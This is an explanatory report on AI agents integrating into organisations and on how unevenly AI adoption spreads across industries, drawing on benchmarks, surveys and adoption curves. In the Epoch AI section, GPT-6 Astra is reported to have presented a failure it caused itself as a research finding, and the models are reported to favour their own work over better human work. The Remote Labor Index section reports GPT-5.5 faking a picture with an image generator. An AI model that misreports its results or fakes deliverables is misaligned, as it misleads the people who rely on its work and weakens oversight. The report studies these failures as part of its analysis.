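Airbnb's gain looks safer than most because the project took six weeks instead of an estimated year and a half, so even if the estimate was far off, AI probably saved time. The project was also unusually easy to check, since each file either ran correctly or didn't. Old pension software may have no tests. AI can write tests that record everything the software does, but they won't show whether an odd rule from 1987 is a mistake or a promise to a group of retired railway workers, so the company has to find somebody who knows.

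### Using software as a clerk does

An AI agent can sometimes use old software as it is. It looks at the screen, moves the pointer and types, as a clerk would, so nobody has to write code to connect the systems.

Until recently, models were poor at using computers. OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser's settings, gives the model a working computer and checks the result. Amodei recalled that Anthropic's first model for controlling a computer scored about 15 percent in late 2024, and that its models had reached 65 to 70 percent by early 2026. People score about 72 percent. Amodei told Patel that computer use still had to become more reliable, and that this was one of the things holding back deployment.

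Small error rates add up over a long task. If paying an invoice takes ten actions and the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it will complete all ten without a mistake about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent, that rises to about 90 percent, but the wholesaler with 20,000 invoices will still have nearly 2,000 with a mistake. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do much better than this.

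Newer models make simple mistakes much less often. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, tried Anthropic's latest model before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls it "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that equals most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Longer tasks, weaker judgment

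Integration projects last for weeks or months, so it matters how long a task an agent can complete. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the same task.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR had measured a time horizon of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If that pace continued, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of one person's work, in the summer of 2027.

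The speed of AI improvement is better established than the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

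Real work also seems to be much harder for AI than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google found in their own offices. The projected length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Some of the gap may come from the projections, which estimate this length from a model's scores on other tests. But a factor of 33 is large, and both companies are about as good at using AI as any organisation could be.

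The models do worst when the task needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company integrating AI needs this kind of judgment to choose which task to automate and decide what a fair test would be. An agent may therefore be able to connect the wholesaler's order records to its payment system in an afternoon, but be poor at judging whether the wholesaler should have started with invoices.

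### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Epoch is a small organisation with a strong interest in AI, so it has few of the obstacles that Amodei described. Its staff judged the models' work by the standards they apply to one another's.

In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this doesn't put the models 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI would also have rejected or returned every one of these pieces of work if an employee had handed it in, and somebody would still have to find and fix each mistake.

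One of the mistakes matters for integration in particular. In a trial experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that tested its own connection to a payment system this way might attribute a fault in its own code to the invoices.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of test results. A company that chose between them by their test scores could easily pick the worse one for its purpose. The models also tended to prefer their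 own work to better work by people, which is another reason not to let an agent approve its own integration.

Both rounds support Patel's view that ability is still a limit, since Epoch AI would gladly have handed over more work. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Adoption quickly followed in this small and willing organisation, whose staff now use AI for part of that work every day. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow in the same way as models meet the standard for each.

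### What companies told researchers

Builders also named reliability as their greatest difficulty in *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 study by Melissa Pan and colleagues. The study drew on a survey of 306 people who build or run agents and interviews with the teams behind 20 systems. Sixty-eight percent of the agents in use took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74 percent of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the results. Many builders had deliberately given their agents little freedom, because a short, predictable process is easier to check.

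A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed people at 52 organisations for a report in July 2025. The report became famous for its claim that 95 percent of companies had seen no measurable return from generative AI, but the evidence was too thin to establish this. The report attributed failed trials mainly to systems that didn't remember corrections or adapt to the company's way of working, and less to regulation or a shortage of skilled staff. That is very close to Patel's complaint about his transcripts. However, the project develops technology for agents that remember, so it had some reason to favour that explanation. Both studies also predate most of the progress of 2026.

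The same report found that projects with an outside partner reached full use about twice as often as those that companies built alone. Companies that hire a partner may have more money or more determined managers, so the partner may not explain the whole difference. But AI developers have clearly concluded that their customers need help.

### Engineers inside the customer's office

A forward deployed engineer works for a technology supplier but builds and connects systems inside a customer's organisation. The data company Palantir made the role well known. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It also agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which would add about 150 such engineers and specialists. The investors include the consultancies McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini, which have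 long sold similar help.

OpenAI's description of a typical project closely matches the steps at the start of this section. Its engineers look for where AI could be most valuable, choose a few of those places with the customer's managers and staff, then build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. A second purchase, Northslope, raised the number of engineers to "hundreds", according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. Anthropic is building a services company for medium-sized businesses. Amazon's cloud business put $100 million into a similar centre in 2023 and another $100 million in 2025.

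All this hiring is fairly strong evidence that agents couldn't do the whole job themselves in mid-2026. A company that sells agents would be unlikely to buy consultancies if its own product could replace them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because engineers in a customer's office help to sell the model as well as to connect it. Axios points out that the leading models have become more alike and that developers now have to compete in other ways.

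Whether the need for engineers will last depends on which part of the work takes up their time. Writing connections between systems is programming, which AI does well, so that part should shrink. Once an engineer has connected a common accounting program for one customer, OpenAI can also turn the connection into a product for other customers. Persuading two departments to share their records is slower to automate. Customers may also want an outsider to recommend an unpopular change, or a person to call when a system fails.

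Factories eventually learned to do without Detroit Edison's free engineers, and the same could happen with AI. A fall in the number of engineers each new project needs would suggest that it is happening, but the developers don't publish that figure. If the number stayed the same while the models improved, the need for engineers would seem likely to last.

In the meantime, there are far too few engineers to help every customer. If 500 engineers worked in pairs and each pair spent three months with a customer, they could help 1,000 customers a year. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products. The engineers will go mainly to large organisations and to companies that the investors own. This will shorten the delay for some customers, but most will have to manage alone or wait for a product.

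### Faster on average, further apart

The effect of doing part of the integration with AI can be worked out with a simple formula. Let T be the time that integration takes without AI, and s the share of that time that AI can speed up. If AI makes that share k times faster, the new time is

T′ = T[(1 − s) + s/k].

The first term in the brackets is the share that goes at the old speed, and the second is what remains of the share that AI speeds up. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

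Suppose two firms would each need 12 months to integrate AI, and AI makes writing and testing software ten times faster. At the first firm, that work makes up 60 percent of the time, so integration takes 12 × (0.4 + 0.06), or about 5.5 months. At the second, it makes up only 30 percent and approvals take most of the rest, so integration takes 12 × (0.7 + 0.03), or about 8.8 months. Both firms finish sooner, but the second now finishes more than three months after the first.

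| Share that AI speeds up | Without AI | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 months | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 12 months | 8.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Gap between the firms | 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Going from 10 to 100 times faster AI saves the first firm only about three weeks and the second about ten days, which slightly widens the gap between them. Likewise, if software companies resemble the first firm and hospitals the second, AI that does part of its own integration will shorten the delay in both fields but widen the gap between them.

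AI can also narrow the gap between organisations. Suppose a bank has 24 months of integration work because it has a great deal of old software, and AI can speed up 60 percent of that work tenfold. Its time falls to about 11 months. A smaller company with 12 months of work, only 30 percent of which AI can speed up, takes 8.8 months. The gap between them shrinks from a year to a little over two months. When AI is very fast, each organisation's delay is close to the number of months that AI can't speed up, which is 9.6 for the bank and 8.4 for the smaller company, so staggering depends mostly on how those months differ.

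The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a longer security review runs alongside the programming, faster programming won't finish the work any sooner. Google's experience gives a rough idea of s for a well-organised company. If its developers were right that AI halved the time for their changes, and AI did its part of the work ten times faster, s was about 56 percent.

Raising s, the share of the work that AI can speed up, saves far more time than raising k, the speedup on that share. If AI could speed up 90 percent of the work tenfold at both of the original firms, they would again finish at the same time, in about 2.3 months. Better models could provide some of the increase in s, particularly in testing and choosing tasks. But the second firm spends most of its time on approvals, so its managers would have to let the AI act without asking them each time.

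## How evenly has AI spread across fields so far?

A new AI model can become available to every field on the same day and still help some fields years before others. It may be better at some kinds of work, some fields may be slower to use it, and the same use may improve results more in one field than in another. The evidence for these three separate gaps varies widely in quality.

### What changes on release day

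Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored higher than Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship, on tests of very different kinds of work. The scores below are Anthropic's, as republished by CodingFleet. Opus 4.8 was closer to a perfect score on some tests than on others, so the last column gives the share of its missing points that Fable 5 gained. On the legal test, for example, Opus 4.8 was 89.6 points short of a perfect score, and Fable 5 gained 2.9 of them.

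| Kind of work | Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Blueprint-Bench 2 | 14.5% | 38.6% | 28% |
| Programming | FrontierCode Diamond | 13.4% | 29.3% | 18% |
| Expert exam questions | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 49.8% | 56.8% | 14% |
| Using a computer | OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% | 85.0% | 10% |
| Legal work | Legal Agent Benchmark | 10.4% | 13.3% | 3% |

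All five scores rose at once, but by this measure the gain in programming was nearly six times the gain in law. Customers can choose between developers, so the best score already available matters more to them than Anthropic's previous score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached 36.2 percent in spatial reasoning, so the best available score there rose by only 2.4 points, compared with 15.9 in programming. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, so a field with little to spend might have gained nothing that day.

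Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, had a different pattern. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that it did about as well at its "High" effort setting as Opus 5.5 did at its maximum on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real project to accept. The main difference was the cost, $6.72 a task instead of $12.82. But Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on a test of freelance work that is mostly not programming. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still beat it on business automation, by 53.9 percent to 51.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also found small gains on some tests and large ones on others, and kept using Opus 5.5 for editing because it was better at that.

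Programming doesn't gain the most from every release. Fable 5.2 also improved at controlling robots, including on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. This gives some support to Amodei's view that broad training generalises, although the test didn't involve physical robots.

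AI is also improving quickly at specialist work. On 1 November the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in 11 specialist domains, including chip design, law, finance and materials science. The best model scored 12 percent that day. By 26 November the best score was 19.3 percent, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The new leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, was comparatively poor at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose domains where they think the best models are worth their price, and left out industries such as government and real estate, so the test provides little evidence about the rest of the economy.

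Safeguards can make some fields wait longer than others for access to abilities that a model already has. Fable 5.2 blocks some requests in cybersecurity and biology, so organisations that need those abilities have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Kan and colleagues suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology mainly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more of the questions. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and most other customers were still waiting in early November.

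### From six freelance projects to ninety-nine

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that clients have paid people to do. Its 240 projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The professionals who originally did them spent an average of 25 hours on each. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and attempts the whole project. It succeeds only if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

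In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, or 38, by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent, or 99, for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better testing conditions probably account for some of the rise up to July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that its researchers had begun using stronger agent software, allowed up to 24 hours a project, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had these advantages and scored only 6.3 and 8.3 percent. Fable 5's larger budget, $150 a project instead of $50, doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since the researchers set both budgets so that few projects would hit the limit.

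The Center for AI Safety reports only an overall success rate for the 240 projects, which cover 23 kinds of work. Each kind has about ten projects on average. Ninety-nine successes would be more than all the projects in nine kinds of average size, so the gain is unlikely to come from programming alone.

The work in the Center's July examples was still uneven. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs were crudely rounded and a jeweller would reject them. Its floor plans were more accurate and its animated advertisement was smoother, yet none of these three pieces would have satisfied a client. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the three-dimensional model it delivered was malformed.

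Longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones. The models could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's task lengths, which come largely from software, are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a given job in another field. AI may also become useful for different parts of the same job at different times, so a composer could have help with one part of a commission years before another.

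Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. Real clients change their minds, forget to send a file or ask for something they don't want. The index also leaves out any work that people can't deliver as a computer file.

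### Which industries use AI?

Official surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI at all. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used it in any business function in the past two weeks. A shop that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot therefore counts as much as a bank that checks every loan with AI.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8 percent of American firms were using AI at the start of May 2026. The share was 39.7 percent in the information sector (which includes software, publishing and telecommunications), 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. Some industries use AI even less. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which also gives national results, puts agriculture, transportation and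 construction among those furthest behind.

AI use didn't change by a statistically significant amount in any of the three sectors between December and May. About 42 percent of information firms and 17 percent of retailers expected to be using AI within six months, which would narrow the gap between them only from 26 points to 25. Such forecasts have recently been fairly accurate. TechInformed, covering a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

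The Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI in November 2025, which makes it hard to measure a full year's change. Until then, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives the national figures under both questions. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. Under the new one, it was 17 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent by October 2026. Changing the question thus added more to the figure than the previous two years of growth had. On the new question alone, use rose by about two-fifths in 11 months, whereas comparing October 2025 with October 2026 would make it look as if use had more than doubled in a year.

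The gap was even wider in Europe. In 2024, about 49 percent of information and communication firms in the European Union used AI, compared with 6 percent of construction firms, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Across all industries, the share rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. These figures cover firms with at least ten employees that use any of a list of AI technologies, including speech recognition and machine learning. Some of the AI on the list long predates chatbots, so the European and American figures aren't directly comparable.

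Differences in firm size may explain part of the gap between industries. In America, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those with four or fewer, and many shops and building firms are tiny. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, the national share for last winter rose from 18 to 32 percent. That may be closer to the share of workers whose employers use AI, though not all of those workers necessarily use it themselves.

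Programmers are far ahead in using AI, even by a much stricter standard. About half of the professional developers in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, said they used AI tools every day, whereas only one retailer in seven reported using AI in the past two weeks. The developers volunteered for the survey and may have been unusually keen on AI, but the difference is still striking.

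### What people ask Claude to do

AI companies can count tasks as well as users. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted about a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot by type of work, and separately examined requests businesses sent through the API. "Use" here means a share of conversations or requests, so one person with a hundred conversations counts a hundred times.

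In August 2025, 36 percent of the chatbot conversations involved computing or mathematical work, mostly programming. Education accounted for about 12 percent and science for 7. Programming and office administration both made up larger shares of API requests than of chatbot conversations. Businesses handed over whole tasks, instead of working through them with the model, in 77 percent of API use, while chatbot users did so about half the time.

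Some other fields were catching up, and some appeared to be falling behind. Over the previous eight months, education's share of Claude use had risen from 9 to 12 percent, while the share for business and financial work had fallen from 6 to 3 percent. Use in a field can grow even as its share falls. If overall use of Claude grew tenfold while the share for business work halved, business use would still grow fivefold.

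New features could quickly change how AI use is spread across fields. After Anthropic added web search and a research mode, the share of conversations that involved research on the internet or in libraries rose ninetyfold, from 0.003 to 0.27 percent. Every user got those features at about the same time, and people who needed them began using them within months.

More than half of Claude use in India was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide, and places that used Claude more per person also used it for a wider range of work. This pattern would fit programmers adopting AI first everywhere and other professions following. But the data compare countries at a single moment, so they don't show whether use broadened over time within any country, and India's very large software industry could also explain its high share of programming.

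Claude's usage records are the weakest evidence on how evenly AI is spread across fields now, because they predate all the models of 2026. They also exaggerate programmers' share of all AI use, because Claude is especially popular with programmers.

### Where have results changed?

Mathematics has the clearest results, because people can check that a proof is correct and new. AI's progress from school arithmetic to a Millennium Prize problem changed Patel's forecast. Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard had started a project to do the same, with funding for five years. Anthropic says the model also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

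Some software teams undoubtedly work much faster with AI. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 to complete software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible. An engineer at the software company Vercel said that Fable 5.2 got his team's projects through to approval in days, after weeks of slow progress with other models. Franzen notes that Anthropic selected this testimonial for its launch, so it shows that such gains are possible but not that they are typical. It does fit Goldman Sachs's finding of large gains in software.

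For most other fields, researchers have to rely on employment, which is a poor substitute for performance. A hospital that treated a tenth more patients with the same staff would have improved a great deal, but employment figures would not show it. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Existing workplaces lost slightly more jobs in industries where language models could do more of the work, but the difference was 1.1 points for a typical step up in exposure, with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

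Esposito and Zhang also modeled how a sudden change would affect employment. In their model, if AI becomes 50 percent more efficient overnight, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent, because firms need fewer hours for the same work until they find new customers. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent. American payrolls show no sudden drop, which is a reason to reject a large, sudden effect throughout the economy. But as Esposito and Zhang say, this doesn't help distinguish a slow spread from no effect, since both would look the same so far.

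Differences between occupations may show up sooner. Esposito and Zhang cite research that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In Denmark, however, researchers using detailed government records ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after adoption. AI could be affecting young Americans before Danish workers, or something else could be hurting young Americans, such as a slump in hiring by software companies.

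Small gains from AI would be hard to see in productivity figures at present levels of use. If AI made every firm that uses it 5 percent more productive, productivity would rise by 2 percent in the information sector, where 40 percent of firms use it, and by 0.7 percent in retail, where 14 percent do. That difference of 1.3 percentage points is smaller than the normal year-to-year changes in many industries. Flat figures therefore don't show that retailers who use AI get nothing from it.

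### When should the clock start?

Comparing AI's spread with that of electricity or computers depends on when each technology is said to begin. Esposito and Zhang start each one with what they call its first usable product. For electricity this is the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896, for computers the first mass-market PCs in 1977, for the internet its commercial opening in 1995, and for AI the release of GPT-2 in February 2019. Measured from these dates, 45 percent of employed American adults were using generative AI for their jobs after seven years. The internet had reached 42 percent after six years, and computers took 16 years to reach 46 percent.

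GPT-2 is an odd starting point for AI. The PCs of 1977 were on sale in shops, whereas OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, which few people outside research had any use for. Esposito and Zhang also date when each technology became a mass standard, using the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from those dates, AI took about three and a half years to reach a level that computers took 12 years to reach, which is a larger lead than when counting from GPT-2 and the 1977 PCs.

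Niagara is a late starting point for electricity, because factories had probably been using electric drive since 1883. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara, or 21 years after 1883. Both choices make AI look slower relative to electricity than the alternatives would.

None of this changes the gaps between fields. If retailers reach some level of use three years after software companies do, the gap is three years whether we count from 2019 or 2022. Esposito and Zhang's comparison tracks the whole economy, so it doesn't show how staggered adoption was across industries.

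### How many years apart are the fields?

The Census figures give a gap in percentage points, but staggering is a gap in time. The simple S-shaped curve that Petsas used offers a way to convert one into the other. If ω is the share of firms using a technology, the odds on that curve, ω/(1 − ω), grow at the constant rate δ. Two industries on the same curve are therefore separated by

gap in years = ln(odds in the leading industry ÷ odds in the lagging one) ÷ δ.

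In May, 39.7 percent of information firms and 14 percent of retailers used AI, which gives odds of about 0.66 and 0.16. The first is about four times the second, a difference of 1.4 in log odds. National use rose from 17 to 24 percent in 11 months, so the log odds grew by about 0.47 a year (δ). At that rate, retailers are about three years behind information firms, and an industry where 10 percent of firms used AI would be nearly four years behind.

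An older Census survey allows a rough check of the three-year estimate. In autumn 2023, 13.8 percent of information firms said they were using AI. Retailers reached about that level in May 2026, two and a half years later. The 2023 question was narrower, so under today's question information firms would have passed 14 percent even earlier. The lag is therefore at least two and a half years, and the estimate of three looks reasonable.

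| Technology | Leaders and followers | What counts as arrival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at home | American cities and farms | Household supply | Over 30 years |
| Hybrid corn | Iowa and Georgia | Half of eventual planting | 14.5 years |
| Computers | First and last American sectors | A substantial share of capital | Over 10 years |
| AI | American information firms and retailers | Any use in two weeks by 14% of firms | About 3 years |

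The figure for farms comes from Appel and colleagues. On these numbers, AI's gap is by far the shortest, but its standard is also much easier to meet than the others. A sector had to spend heavily before computers made up a noticeable part of its capital, while a shop can meet the Census Bureau's standard for AI in an afternoon. Email also spread quickly and evenly by a similar standard, while banks were far ahead of bus companies in rebuilding their operations around the internet. A fair comparison with computers would require measuring how much of each industry's work depends on AI, which no official survey yet does.

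The gap could also grow. It grew between Iowa and Georgia because Georgia's farmers switched more slowly once they had suitable seed. American retailers seem to be keeping up so far. On a curve with a δ of 0.47, the share using AI would rise from 14 percent in May to 17 percent in November, which is what retailers told the Census Bureau they expected.

### One jump or a staggered spread?

The evidence favours the view that AI's capabilities improve in many fields at once, though by very unequal amounts. A single release improved programming, spatial reasoning and legal work, and within 13 months AI went from failing at nearly all freelance projects to completing two-fifths of them. The record of adoption fits a staggered spread, but over a shorter period than with earlier technologies. Programmers adopted AI first, then other people who work with documents, with shops, farms and building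 sites a few years behind. The most closely regulated uses in medicine may take longer, if the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of three to five years is right.

AI has changed mathematics and software, but in almost every other field the gains are either absent or too small to measure. These results don't yet show whether AI is at an early stage of staggered adoption or whether it helps a few fields enormously and the others hardly at all.

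The Census survey could show fairly soon which of these two explanations is right. If retailers are simply three years behind, about 40 percent of them should be using AI by the middle of 2029. If their share levels off at 20 percent while models keep improving, most shops probably have little use for AI, and the apparent delay in 2026 would be a permanent difference.
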